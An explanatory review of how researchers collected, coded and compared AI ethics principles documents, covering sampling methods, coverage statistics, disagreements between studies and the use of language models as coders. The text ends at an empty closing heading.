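# Mapping AI ethics principles: how the documents were collected, coded and compared

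## What AI principles documents are and how researchers collected them

An AI principles document is a published text in which an organisation says how people ought to develop, use or govern artificial intelligence. Most list headings such as fairness, privacy or safety, with a few lines on each, though some run to hundreds of pages. From about 2016, companies, governments, professional bodies and campaign groups published hundreds of these documents. Researchers soon began to catalogue them to find out whether the issuers agreed with one another and whether the documents affected what the issuers did. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), at ETH Zurich, reviewed 84 documents. A team at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compared 36 in a white paper of January 2020, and AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, kept a public inventory of more than 160.

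Google's list of June 2018 is a typical company example, though its cause is unusually clear. Under Project Maven, the company had developed AI to analyse drone footage for the US military. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees signed a petition against the partnership in April and dozens resigned the following month. On 7 June Google published seven objectives. Its AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, meet safety standards, be accountable to people, protect privacy, uphold scientific excellence and be available for uses that accord with the other six. The company also named four things it would not pursue: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. The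 wording leaves Google considerable discretion, because it does not specify which norms apply to surveillance and allows the company to proceed despite a material risk of harm if it believes the benefits substantially outweigh the risks.

The Asilomar principles came out of a conference rather than from a single company or government. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought researchers and industry leaders to Asilomar, California, for three days in January 2017. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology, and then tried to distil that list into principles. The conference ended with 23 principles.

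Governments have also adopted AI principles through the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD convened more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Ministers adopted the resulting *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* on 22 May 2019. It contains five principles: inclusive growth and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. It also makes five recommendations on national policy. A month later, G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from the text. The OECD revised the Recommendation in 2023 and 2024, partly to cover generative AI. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions endorse it.

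These texts are what lawyers call soft law, meaning rules or guidance that seek to influence conduct without being legally binding. Google promised "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", but it wrote the standards itself and could change them, as it did on 4 February 2025. An OECD recommendation carries more weight. JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI regulation, describes such recommendations as a political commitment that governments are expected to try to carry out, although most OECD instruments have no legal force. *Worldwide AI ethics*, a review of 200 documents by Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), classed 98% as offering non-binding guidelines and 4.5% as proposing binding rules (a document could do both).

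In the same review, 129 of the 200 documents date from just three years, 2017 to 2019, and 61 from 2018 alone. SAP published principles in the same year as Google. The European Commission, the British House of Lords and the government of Singapore set up expert committees. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, issued a statement on algorithmic transparency, and the campaign groups Access Now and Amnesty International issued the Toronto Declaration on discrimination in machine learning.

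Hardly any AI principles documents appeared in academic journals. They are grey literature, meaning reports, web pages and policies that scholarly databases don't index. No complete register of them existed in 2018 and none exists now, so anyone who wants to compare them must first decide what counts as an AI principles document and then search for them.

### A search with written rules

Jobin and colleagues conducted a scoping review, a structured search that maps what exists on a subject without grading its quality. They first piloted their protocol. A document qualified if a public or private institution had issued it, its title or description referred explicitly to AI or a related notion, it expressed a moral preference for a defined course of action, and it was in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. They excluded academic papers and legal texts. They searched in stages, removing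 duplicates as they went.

| Stage | What the team went through | New documents | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link lists | 68 entries on four web pages | 27 | 27 |
| Web search, top results | First 30 Google results for each of six phrases (180 links) | 13 | 40 |
| Web search, lower results | Results 31 to 200 for each phrase (1,020 links) | 15 | 55 |
| Citations | Full texts and reference lists of documents already found | 17 | 72 |
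| Late additions | New publications up to 23 April 2019 | 12 | 84 |

The main strength of this procedure is that readers can see where the documents came from. They can also see that it favored documents already known to the people who compiled the link lists. Nearly a third of the sample came from these lists, which were personal or institutional collections: one by the philosopher Paula Boddington, one on the blog of the roboticist Alan Winfield, and two on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which had itself issued the Asilomar principles.

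The team logged out of personal accounts, cleared its cookies and used private browsing so that Google would not tailor the results to the researchers, but Google's ranking still affected which documents they found. The top 180 links gave 13 new documents and the next 1,020 gave 15, so eligible texts still appeared far down the list, but at a much lower rate. The citation stage then added documents that other issuers had mentioned. A text from an obscure organisation had little chance of being included if it was on no list, ranked low in Google and was not cited.

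Jobin and colleagues accepted documents in five languages, but all six of their search phrases were in English ("AI principles", "ethical AI" and so on). They could find a French or Italian document only through an English query, a link list or a citation. They acknowledge that their corpus may lean towards English for this reason. It contains no document from an issuer in China.

Ministers adopted the OECD principles 29 days after the search ended, so the most cited review of the period omits what was probably its most influential intergovernmental text. Corrêa and colleagues name the OECD Recommendation among the documents in that review's sample, but it does not appear in the published list.

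Companies issued 19 of the 84 documents and government agencies 18. Academic and research institutions account for 9, intergovernmental or supranational bodies for 8, non-profits and professional associations for 7 each, and alliances of companies for 4. The remaining 12 include a trade union federation, a political party and four documents that the team could not classify. By country, the United States leads with 21 and the United Kingdom follows with 13, together more than a third of the total. Japan has 4, and Germany, France and Finland 3 each. (The preprint has 20 for the United States and 14 for the United Kingdom, because in it the team listed a paper by the Information Accountability Foundation as British and later moved it to the American column.)

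These are counts of documents, not organisations or pages. The AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, accounts for three of the 21 American entries with its reports for 2016, 2017 and 2018. The engineers' association IEEE appears twice, with two versions of *Ethically Aligned Design*. A company web page with half a dozen short principles counts as much as either version. This rule is defensible for a map of who has published principles, but it gives more weight to organisations with several documents.

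### Thirty-six documents on one chart

The Harvard team used purposive sampling, choosing documents for their variety or influence rather than trying to find them all. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), the lead author recalls that in early 2018 she seemed to hear of new principles "every other day" and kept them in "a clutter of open browser tabs and printouts". As she skimmed them, she recognised recurring vocabulary but could not tell how similar the texts were, and she felt she needed a standard for comparing them.

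In June 2019, the Berkman Klein Center (2019) released a draft of its chart of AI principles documents with a form for comments, and announced that a white paper on assumptions and methods would follow that summer. The paper came out in January 2020. According to *Worldwide AI Ethics*, a later preprint of the review by Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024), the Harvard team settled on 36 documents so that readers could compare individual texts side by side in a single graphic.

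The team narrowed the set to 36 by keeping only prominent documents about AI in general. It dropped texts that described the technology without recommending anything, texts on a single application such as facial recognition, and texts on related fields such as robotics and data science. Governments issued 13 of the 36, companies 8, coalitions from several sectors 7, and professional associations and non-governmental organisations 5. Corrêa and colleagues count two more from intergovernmental bodies, which brings the total to only 35, but they also report a percentage of 67% for that group, which suggests that it had three documents.

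Hand-picking let the team include documents that a search would have missed. The team's 36 documents include a Chinese white paper on AI standardisation and texts from Latin America, while the 84 from Zurich include nothing from China or Latin America except through international bodies. The smaller set is arguably better for closely comparing wording across different kinds of issuer.

The Harvard sample is a poor measure of how common anything is. Governments make up 36% of it and 21% of the Zurich sample, a difference that comes from what the Harvard team selected, not from a change in who was publishing. Each document also accounts for nearly three percentage points of the Harvard sample, so swapping one or two can noticeably change a result. People at an American university decided which documents counted as "prominent", and their collection began with those the lead author came across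 online.

### An inventory open to anyone

AlgorithmWatch launched its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* in April 2019 as a work in progress. On the inventory's original page, the organisation said it had probably missed many guidelines, because it could not read the languages they were written in or because the issuers had barely announced them, and it invited readers to send them in.

AlgorithmWatch and Jobin and colleagues in Zurich were collecting documents in the same month, but they reached different conclusions about who was issuing them. AlgorithmWatch reported that only a few companies had written their own frameworks and that most came from coalitions, or from institutions such as universities that then invited others to sign. Jobin and colleagues found that companies were the largest single group of issuers. The most likely explanation is that AlgorithmWatch's inventory was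 new and had few entries. A year later, *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) described the private sector, governments and civil society as roughly equally represented.

AlgorithmWatch upgraded its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* in April 2020. It revised the categories, added a search and filter function, and sorted the entries by whether the issuer had means of ensuring compliance (very few did). It left out adopted legislation because laws are binding by definition. Reported sizes for the upgraded inventory differ. Haas and Gießler give "more than 160" guidelines, the inventory's front page gives 167, and its About page (2020) gives 173. AlgorithmWatch does not explain the difference on either page.

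None of these figures is an exact count of distinct documents. The Internet Society's policy paper on machine learning appears twice, under "Internet Society" and "The Internet Society". The French government's Villani report also appears twice, as does a paper on gender inclusion, which is listed once as an international document and once as a Swiss one. A *New York Times* piece called "Seeking Ground Rules for A.I." is listed as a private-sector recommendation. One would expect such errors when volunteers send in material and a small staff checks it.

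The same openness brought in issuers that a search for prominent documents would miss, such as a design studio in Hungary, a French group with a Hippocratic oath for data scientists, and the Republic of Užupis, a self-declared republic in a district of Vilnius. That breadth is very useful to someone looking for examples or for a first list to clean up. But the collection still depends on who hears about the project and fills in a form, and an organisation in Lagos or Jakarta was less likely to hear about it than one in Berlin.

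An open inventory also has to be maintained. AlgorithmWatch built its inventory without dedicated funding, and its attempts to hand the work to volunteers failed. In April 2024 it stopped accepting submissions and left the site online as an archive. The list had stopped growing long before then. The front page gives April 2020 as the last update, and no entry has a later date. The inventory therefore covers only the first wave of documents and includes none from the years in which generative AI reached the general public.

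### Building on other people's lists

Corrêa and colleagues, a team based mainly in Porto Alegre, Brazil, later combined the 167 documents in the AlgorithmWatch archive with 90 from Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles, a second public repository. They removed the duplicates, then searched the web for more documents using phrases such as "Robotics Ethics", "Data Ethics" and "Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct". They accepted texts in English, Portuguese, French, German or Spanish, and finished with 200. They must have dropped at least 57 of the 257 repository entries, and more if the web search added any documents.

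The Brazilian team collected documents widely because it argues that a study of what different countries and organisations think about AI shouldn't filter texts by popularity. This is a fair criticism of any sample of prominent documents. It fits the Zurich review less well, because that review's rules don't mention prominence, although Google's ranking and the citation stage probably favoured better-known documents to some extent. The Brazilian team also used search engines, and its sample inherited any selection effects in the two repositories it drew on. It published its dataset so that others can check and extend the work, and it complains that none of the earlier reviews had done so in a usable form.

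The larger sample is no more evenly spread across countries. The United States supplies 58 of the 200 documents, or 29%, compared with 25% in the Zurich sample. The United Kingdom has 24 and Germany 20. China now appears, with 11, as does Latin America, with 7, but India and Africa have only one each. Governments and companies are again level, at 24% each.

Corrêa and colleagues attribute the gaps in their sample to the limited range of languages they speak, the lack of representative databases and not knowing where to look. They also suspect that looking for "guidelines" excludes relevant work. Seventeen of the African Union's 55 member states had privacy or data protection laws, Mauritius had published a national AI strategy, and African scholars were writing about AI ethics, yet hardly any of this took the form of a guideline. A search for lists of principles will mostly find documents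 from places where organisations write such lists, and searching longer does little to change that.

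## How texts were turned into lists of principles and percentages

After collecting the documents, researchers read them and label passages by their content, a process social scientists call coding. They then group related labels into themes and count how many documents have at least one label in each theme. Dividing that count by the number of documents in the sample gives the theme's coverage. Coverage depends partly on how the researchers grouped the labels, and the main studies of AI principles grouped them differently.

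### From 3,457 labels to 11 principles

Jobin and colleagues started without a list of principles. One researcher read all 84 documents in NVivo, a program for analysing text, and labelled every relevant passage, making up new labels as needed. This gave 3,457 labels, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted those 1,180 into categories, and the categories into broader ones, until they had 13. They merged two of these into others with very similar meanings, which left 11.

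| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Coverage | Some of the labels it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% | explainability, interpretability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% | non-discrimination, diversity, access, remedy, challenge |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | 71% | safety, security, harm, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% | accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
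| Privacy | 47 | 56% | personal or private information |
| Beneficence | 41 | 49% | well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% | consent, choice, self-determination |
| Trust | 28 | 33% | trust only |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% | dignity only |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% | social security, cohesion |

The team took the narrow labels from the documents but drew on the academic literature in ethics for the broad categories. Beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm), autonomy and justice are the four standard principles of medical ethics, and the team worked in a health ethics lab. A company's promise of "safe and secure" AI was coded under non-maleficence, although the company had probably never used that word.

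The categories differ in breadth. Justice and fairness covers about sixteen labels, while trust and dignity have one each. A document can qualify for a broader category in many more ways, so part of the gap between justice at 81% and dignity at 15% may come from how the labels were grouped rather than from what issuers cared about.

Two researchers with a background in ethics checked the categories for consistency, but the article does not report how often they agreed. It is also a little unclear who did the first round. The methods section describes one researcher labelling the text, while the limitations section describes two reviewers coding independently. The later rounds worked on the existing labels, so if one person did the first round and overlooked a sentence on privacy, nobody was likely to find it afterwards.

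### Forty-seven principles in eight themes

In the Harvard white paper *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020) settled their list of 47 principles much earlier, after about twenty documents. They sorted the principles, which include consent and the right to erasure of personal data, into eight themes. A document counts towards a theme if it contains any one of the theme's principles.

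A fixed list makes documents easier to compare because the coder asks the same 47 questions of each. But when a document contains an idea that isn't on the list, the coder has to record it under an existing principle or leave it out.

The coverage figures below come from the white paper, as quoted by Corrêa and colleagues. The document counts follow from these figures and the total of 36 documents. The last column gives the closest match in the Zurich list, though the match is often loose.

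| Harvard theme | Documents (of 36) | Coverage | Closest category in Jobin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 36 | 100% | Justice and fairness |
| Privacy | 35 | 97% | Privacy, but consent is under freedom and autonomy |
| Accountability | 35 | 97% | Responsibility, but appeal and remedy are under justice |
| Transparency and explainability | 34 | 94% | Transparency |
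| Safety and security | 29 | 81% | Non-maleficence |
| Professional responsibility | 28 | 78% | Responsibility, in part |
| Human control of technology | 25 | 69% | Freedom and autonomy, in part |
| Promotion of human values | 25 | 69% | Beneficence, but access to technology is under justice |

Fjeld and colleagues also looked for references to human rights. They found them in 88% of company documents and 80% of those from civil society, but in only 67% of intergovernmental and 46% of government documents. Corrêa and colleagues call this finding perhaps surprising. The gap between companies and governments is large, but it rests on few documents (seven of eight from companies and six of 13 from governments).

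### Where a right of appeal goes

Google's 2018 list of principles comes close to promising that people can appeal against an automated decision. Under the heading "Be accountable to people", the company said it would design systems with "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal".

In the Zurich scheme, Jobin and colleagues put appeal under justice and fairness, along with challenge, redress and remedy, and cite Google's list there. The "relevant explanations" in Google's text fall under transparency, and the word "accountable" in its heading falls under responsibility. Fjeld and colleagues put the ability to appeal under accountability, as Google did.

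Both placements make sense, because a chance to contest a decision is part of a fair procedure and also a way of holding the decision-maker to account. The choice hardly affects the totals in Google's case, since the company also promised to avoid unfair bias and so counts under fairness in either scheme. But a document that includes a right of appeal and nothing else on fairness or accountability would raise the figure for justice in the Zurich count and the figure for accountability in the Harvard count.

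A reader who sees "justice and fairness, 81%" and thinks of biased algorithms may be partly wrong. Some of the 68 documents in that category could have been counted because they discuss complaints procedures, and the article's table does not give separate counts for the labels within a category. Jobin and colleagues report that companies wrote about discrimination much less often than about fairness or bias, a difference the 81% figure also doesn't show.

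### Why privacy scores 56% in one study and 97% in the other

The two studies differ most on privacy, which appears in 47 of 84 documents in one and 35 of 36 in the other, although both teams worked on the same kind of text in the same period.

The studies differ in two ways that could contribute to their different results. Jobin and colleagues searched widely for documents, while Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard picked prominent ones about AI in general. The teams also grouped principles differently. Jobin and colleagues filed consent under freedom and autonomy, while Fjeld and colleagues filed it under privacy, so a document that only asked for consent to data collection would count towards privacy in the Harvard study but not in the other.

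The grouping probably explains little of the 41-point gap between the studies. Fjeld and colleagues have a separate entry for general mentions of privacy, which they found in 33 documents, or 92%. The more specific principles in the theme, including consent, add only two documents. Without them, the gap would still be 36 points.

In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 guidelines that he considered relevant in the international debate. He used a stricter rule than the other two teams, counting an issue only if the document discussed it in at least one paragraph, unless the whole document consisted of brief mentions. Even so, 17 of the 21 guidelines (81%) covered privacy. This suggests that well-known documents cover privacy more often than the wider field does.

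Nineteen of Hagendorff's 21 documents are also in Jobin and colleagues' Zurich sample, one of them in a different version. Hagendorff found that about 15 of those 19 discuss privacy. If Jobin and colleagues coded them the same way, only about half of the other 65 documents in their sample mention privacy. Those 65 include reports on narrower subjects, such as a Finnish ministry's report on work and a paper on gender inclusion, whose writers had less reason to discuss it.

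This inference assumes that two readings of the same documents match, which they may not. A coder who makes up labels while reading might miss a mention of privacy that a coder with a checklist would look for, and that alone could lower the Zurich figure. To settle this, someone would have to take the documents both teams used and code them under both schemes. Until then, neither 56% nor 97% is a good estimate of how many AI principles documents in general mention privacy.

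### What disappears inside a theme

The 97% for privacy also combines general endorsements with specific protections that far fewer documents mention. Of the 36 documents in the sample, 92% mention privacy in general terms, but only nine (25%) mention consent to the use of personal data, and two (6%) mention the right to erasure, which lets people have their data deleted on request.

In the Berkman Klein Center interview, Fjeld also recalled wanting to know which documents were the big outliers. The 47 principles are much more useful for finding them than the eight themes.

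The choice of headings can make a subject more or less visible, as sustainability shows. The Zurich list treats it as a separate principle, found in 14 documents, so Jobin and colleagues could point out that it was badly underrepresented. The Harvard scheme includes environmental responsibility as one item under accountability, so a document about the energy use of AI counts towards accountability's 97%. Anyone who reads only the eight Harvard headings will not learn that the scheme covers the environment or that documents rarely mention it.

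Hagendorff used 22 issues, more than the number of headings either team used, and put sustainability in the same row as the common good and well-being. That row includes 15 of the 21 documents (71%). Another row, for hidden costs such as energy and the labour of people who label data, includes one document. Corrêa and colleagues report that only 4% of Hagendorff's documents cite sustainability, which matches the hidden costs row rather than the row that names sustainability. The table supports either figure, depending on how sustainability is defined.

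The 4% also raises the question of how many documents he compared. The preprint covers 21 and the 2020 journal version covers 22. Corrêa and colleagues report 21, but their percentages for his study (77% for accountability, privacy and justice, and 68% for transparency) match 17 and 15 documents out of 22. Out of 21, they would be 81% and 71%.

Hagendorff also treats transparency differently from the other two studies. He counted transparency and explainability separately, at 15 and 10 documents, so transparency ranks behind privacy, accountability and fairness, which have 17 each. Jobin and colleagues combined the two. If they are combined in Hagendorff's table, 18 of the 21 documents (86%) include at least one of them, which puts transparency at the top of his list and almost matches its coverage in Jobin and colleagues' study. The results appear to differ on the most common principle because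 Hagendorff separated being open about a system from being able to explain it.

Longer documents do not cover proportionally more issues. Microsoft's 75-word principles cover six of Hagendorff's issues, while the 108,092-word first edition of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* covers 18.

A single reader can also miss things. Hagendorff wrote that none of the guidelines discusses existential threats from AI, but his sample includes the Asilomar principles, one of which calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks". The mention is brief, but the document has only 646 words, so it should have counted under his own exception for short texts.

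Corrêa and colleagues identified 17 principles in 200 documents, which included practical guides and software tools as well as statements of principle. They argue that even a purely practical tool rests on some principle. Software for removing bias from a model, for example, presupposes fairness. This is reasonable, but it means a coder may have to infer a principle that the issuer never wrote down.

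The four studies have lists of 8, 11, 17 and 22 entries because each team stopped merging labels at a different point. No count is more correct than the others, since a team that merges more labels will report fewer principles with higher coverage.

### Language models as coders

Coding by hand is slow, and some researchers now use language models for part of the work. Two studies from 2026 did this with government and policy documents rather than lists of principles, but the task is much the same.

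In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) studied 49 AI governance documents from 19 US states, 31 of them from North Carolina. They used five categories, including the formal rules a state has set up and the ways an affected person can complain or get a decision corrected. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to propose labels without the categories and, separately, to propose where the five categories applied. They then used a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, to suggest how the two sets of labels matched. This is close to the Zurich procedure, with a model in place of the first reader.

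For every assignment the team kept, a researcher checked the label against the source text. This catches wrong labels but not passages the model overlooked, so two researchers also coded ten randomly chosen documents each, deciding whether each of the five categories was present. Of their 100 yes-or-no decisions, 97 matched the model's.

The 97% agreement is good, but it was easier to reach than it looks. Gaikwad and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.808, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 84% agreement, most likely because nearly all the documents contained nearly all of the categories. The check was also done at the level of whole documents, while the final dataset has 8,589 separate labels. The researchers acknowledge that finding every missed passage would need a separate measure,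 and they left all judgements about which rules were legally binding to human readers.

*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026), from the government-backed Japan AI Safety Institute, compared the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute with nine other policy documents under 15 fixed categories. ChatGPT-5.2 extracted the activities in each document, with supporting quotations, and assigned each activity to exactly one category. When the choice was uncertain, it also had to name the next best category, so a right of appeal would still be assigned to one category, but the alternative would be recorded.

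Five other models then used the same extracts to score how similar each pair of documents was in each category, from 0 to 5. The scores differed substantially between models despite identical instructions, especially for content authentication, meaning watermarks and other ways of identifying AI-generated material.

Three AI safety researchers scored two of the pairs by hand. The models' scores differed from theirs by one to two points on average, which is a lot on a five-point scale. Semitsu and colleagues say the three experts agreed closely with one another, but the published scores only partly support this. Any two experts differed by about 0.8 of a point on average, and by nearly a full point on the second pair of documents. On security, for instance, the three gave that pair 0, 2 and 3. The experts still agreed with one another more than the models agreed with them, but their scores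 were not a very consistent standard for judging the models.

All five scoring models had downloadable weights, and two were fairly small, so stronger models might come closer to the experts' scores. Semitsu and colleagues also think a more detailed scoring guide and worked examples would help. For now, they advise combining several models and using the output as a draft for a person to review. Their experiment did not test the step that most resembles coding, because they held ChatGPT's extracts and categories fixed. If ChatGPT missed a passage or put it in the wrong category, all five models and all three experts worked from the same mistake.

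## Whether the counts show agreement

Jobin and colleagues reported "an emerging convergence" around five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy. Each appears in more than half of their 84 documents, though none of the 11 principles they identified appears in all of them. Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard went further, suggesting that their eight themes may be the "normative core" of a principle-based approach to AI. They also found that later documents tended to cover all eight, and took this as a sign that the discussion was beginning to converge, at least among the communities that wrote the documents.

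Convergence means change over time, and only the Harvard observation about later documents addresses change. Jobin and colleagues counted all documents up to April 2019 together, so their figures show how much the documents overlap but not whether the overlap was growing. Corrêa and colleagues looked at separate years and found that the leading principles kept changing. Fairness, reliability and dignity led in 2014, when transparency was not in the top ten. Accountability came first in 2017 and transparency in 2018. The rankings for the early years are uncertain because they are based on few documents.

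Even a large and growing overlap would not by itself show that the issuers agree. They would also have to mean the same thing by the same word and make similar choices when two principles conflict. Their lists would have to be more or less independent of one another. For the agreement to count as global, the issuers would also have to represent more than a few countries and kinds of organisation.

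### One word, several meanings

For all 11 principles, Jobin and colleagues found substantial differences in how issuers interpret the principle, why they think it matters, what or whom they apply it to, and how they want to put it into practice.

Transparency, their most common principle, shows all of these differences. Some issuers want developers to disclose source code. Others want disclosure of how a system uses data, its limitations, who is responsible for it, or just that AI is in use. Most value transparency for reducing harm, but some want it for legal reasons or to build trust, and a few connect it with democracy. Data protection offices and non-profits mainly propose audits, while technical solutions come mostly from companies. A document that calls for plain-language explanations and one that calls for outside audits each count once toward transparency's total of 73.

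Responsibility is a harder case because some of the answers about who is responsible are incompatible. Issuers rarely define responsibility. Some hold developers answerable, and others name designers, institutions or the industry. Jobin and colleagues cite six documents whose issuers insist that only humans can ultimately be responsible. They also cite one from the software company Sage, which would hold AI itself accountable in much the same way as a person. Under trust, they cite one document that warns against trusting AI too much and others that call for more trust.

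Corrêa and colleagues found the same problem in their larger sample. In one document, fairness means that AI should provide social and economic opportunities for all, and in another it means that AI should not cause unjust harm. One document recommends grounding the design of AI in "people" generally, while IBM's guide for designers refers to the norms and values of "your user group", which could be a small, select set of customers.

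In the Harvard white paper, Fjeld and colleagues recorded consent to the use of personal data in both the Chinese white paper on AI standardisation and India's national AI strategy, but the two governments had different concerns. The Chinese text calls for a new definition of informed consent and for regulation of AI that could derive more information than people had agreed to disclose. The Indian text warns that people may not understand what they are consenting to, and recommends a mass education campaign. Corrêa and colleagues later looked specifically for differences in meaning, but evidently misread the Chinese text. They described it as accepting the collection of information beyond what people had consented to, which is nearly the reverse of the wording the Harvard team quoted.

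Not every difference is a disagreement. An issuer that wants companies to disclose their use of data need not object to their disclosing a system's limitations too, and a hospital has good reason to explain different things than a bank does. Jobin and colleagues claimed that issuers converged on the importance of five principles, but explicitly denied that they agreed on the content. The examples above are compatible with that modest claim but undermine the idea that a law or technical standard could simply adopt the content the documents share, because on responsibility, at least, they may not share any.

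### When two principles conflict

A coverage count records whether an issuer included a principle, but not what the issuer would give up for it. Jobin and colleagues describe a conflict between two of their five leading principles, fairness and privacy. Developers may need larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias, while privacy and autonomy may require giving people more control over their data. For example, a lender needs to know its applicants' ethnicity to check whether its model treats ethnic groups equally, but some applicants may not want to disclose it. An issuer that endorses both principles is counted under both, even if it gives the lender no guidance on what to do.

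Jobin and colleagues found a similar conflict between issuers that want to avoid harm whatever the benefits and those that accept some harm if the benefits are large enough. The result of weighing harms against benefits also depends on whose well-being counts and who does the weighing. They warned that such unresolved conflicts could undermine attempts at a global agenda for AI ethics.

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that shared principles can hide disagreement. When an initiative has to satisfy many different interests, its members can usually agree only on abstract terms such as "fairness" and "dignity". Philosophers call these essentially contested concepts because people can sincerely and rationally interpret them in conflicting ways, depending on their political and philosophical beliefs. Two organisations can therefore sign the same list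 even though their interpretations lead to different requirements in practice, and the difference appears only when someone has to apply a principle to a particular system.

Mittelstadt also argued that agreement on a principle does not justify the rules that people derive from it. To turn a principle into a design requirement, someone has to make further moral choices and justify each one, taking into account the technology, the setting and local norms. There is also no universally accepted ranking of principles for resolving conflicts between them. Wide support for fairness, for instance, does not show that a particular statistical test of fairness is the right one.

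Medicine also relies on abstract principles, and Mittelstadt asked why they work better there. Doctors share a basic aim, the patient's health, and have legal duties to the patient. They can draw on long-established professional norms, and ethics committees, professional boards and earlier cases help them turn principles into decisions. A doctor who behaves badly can lose the licence to practise. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, come from many disciplines, and often work for companies whose main duty is to shareholders. Mittelstadt was writing before the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024 and places legal duties on some developers, so the two fields now differ less in accountability.

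The best reply to this argument also comes from the comparison with medicine. Doctors still disagree about what health is and how to promote it, and they have to interpret and balance their principles in each case, but those principles gave them a common language for recognising bad practice. Mittelstadt accepts that AI principles can focus debate on common issues, that vague wording at best lets people adapt a requirement to its context, and that persistent disagreement is not a failure of ethics. Corrêa and colleagues cite a similar defence by Seger, who regards principles as a useful starting point for discussing regulation. If this is right, a shared list is useful as an agenda, but it is evidence only that the issuers want to discuss the same subjects.

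Measuring how much attention issuers give each topic provides better evidence of shared concerns than counting mentions. In *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021) scored 112 documents from 25 countries on 25 topics. A document scored 0 if the topic was absent, 1 if it mentioned the topic in passing and 2 if it discussed it substantively, with allowance for short documents. Social responsibility, transparency, bias and fairness, privacy, and safety and reliability had the highest average scores, and all three sectors treated these five as important. But a document can score 2 for both privacy and fairness, so the scores don't show which its issuer would put first.

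### Texts that share a source

Forty organisations independently arriving at the same principle is much stronger evidence of agreement than one writing it and 39 copying it, but the reviews count both cases in the same way. The Harvard sample includes the OECD and G20 principles as two documents, although the texts are identical. The Zurich sample includes the three AI Now reports, two versions of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, and two documents each from IBM, Intel, Microsoft and the US National Science and Technology Council.

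These duplicates make little difference to the totals. Dropping either the OECD or the G20 text would change the share of each of the eight Harvard themes by at most three percentage points. Keeping only one document per issuer in the Zurich sample would remove seven documents and leave 77. Privacy, the least common of the five leading principles, appears in 47 documents. Even if all seven removed documents mentioned it, 40 of the remaining 77 (52%) would still do so, and all five principles would therefore appear in more than half of the sample.

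Borrowing between different issuers is harder to correct for. AI4People, a European initiative, reviewed earlier documents and found that they converged on principles close to those of medical ethics. According to Mittelstadt, the OECD and the European Commission's expert group on AI then endorsed that finding, and the expert group proposed respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability as its own four principles. The Zurich team's 84 documents include both the AI4People framework and the expert group's guidelines, so its evidence of convergence includes an earlier claim of convergence and a document from a group that had accepted that claim. Schiff and colleagues also found that some government documents cite principles and frameworks from non-governmental organisations.

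Borrowing may also explain why later documents in the Harvard sample cover more themes. Someone drafting principles in 2019 could read dozens of earlier lists and include the themes that most of them covered. The result would look like growing agreement even if the writer had thought little about some of those themes.

On the other hand, an organisation that adopts someone else's text does agree to it, at least formally. The G20 includes China, India and Russia, which are not members of the OECD, so its use of the OECD's wording is some evidence of the views of governments outside the OECD. Counting the text twice is reasonable when measuring who has accepted these principles, but misleading when measuring how many groups came up with them separately.

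The reviews are not independent of one another either. Schiff and colleagues kept only the latest version of each document, which removes one kind of duplicate, and still found leading topics similar to those in earlier studies. But they used the Zurich team's list as one of their sources. Several reviews find nearly the same top five topics partly because they read many of the same texts.

### Where the documents come from

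The Zurich sample contains no documents from African or South American countries except through international organisations. Jobin and colleagues saw this as a sign of unequal power. They wrote that richer countries were shaping the debate, which raised concerns about neglecting local knowledge and cultural pluralism. They also warned that a global consensus should not come at the expense of moral and cultural differences.

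Corrêa and colleagues more than doubled the number of documents and covered 37 countries, but their top five principles were similar to those in the earlier reviews. Although they added documents from China and Latin America, this similarity is weak evidence against the concern about representation, because only eight of the 200 documents come from Latin America or Africa. If none of those eight mentioned privacy, its overall coverage would be at most four percentage points lower than if all of them did, so they could hardly have changed the top five.

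Results for separate regions are more informative, though the numbers are small. North America and Europe have the same top five. In Asia, beneficence and non-maleficence rank fifth at 74%, and accountability falls to sixth at 70%. The sample has 23 East Asian documents and a few from elsewhere in Asia, so that gap is about one document. Larger differences appear further down the list. Open source, fair competition and cooperation rank sixth in the United Kingdom at 46%, while freedom, autonomy and democratic values rank sixth in the United States at 38%.

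### What companies leave out

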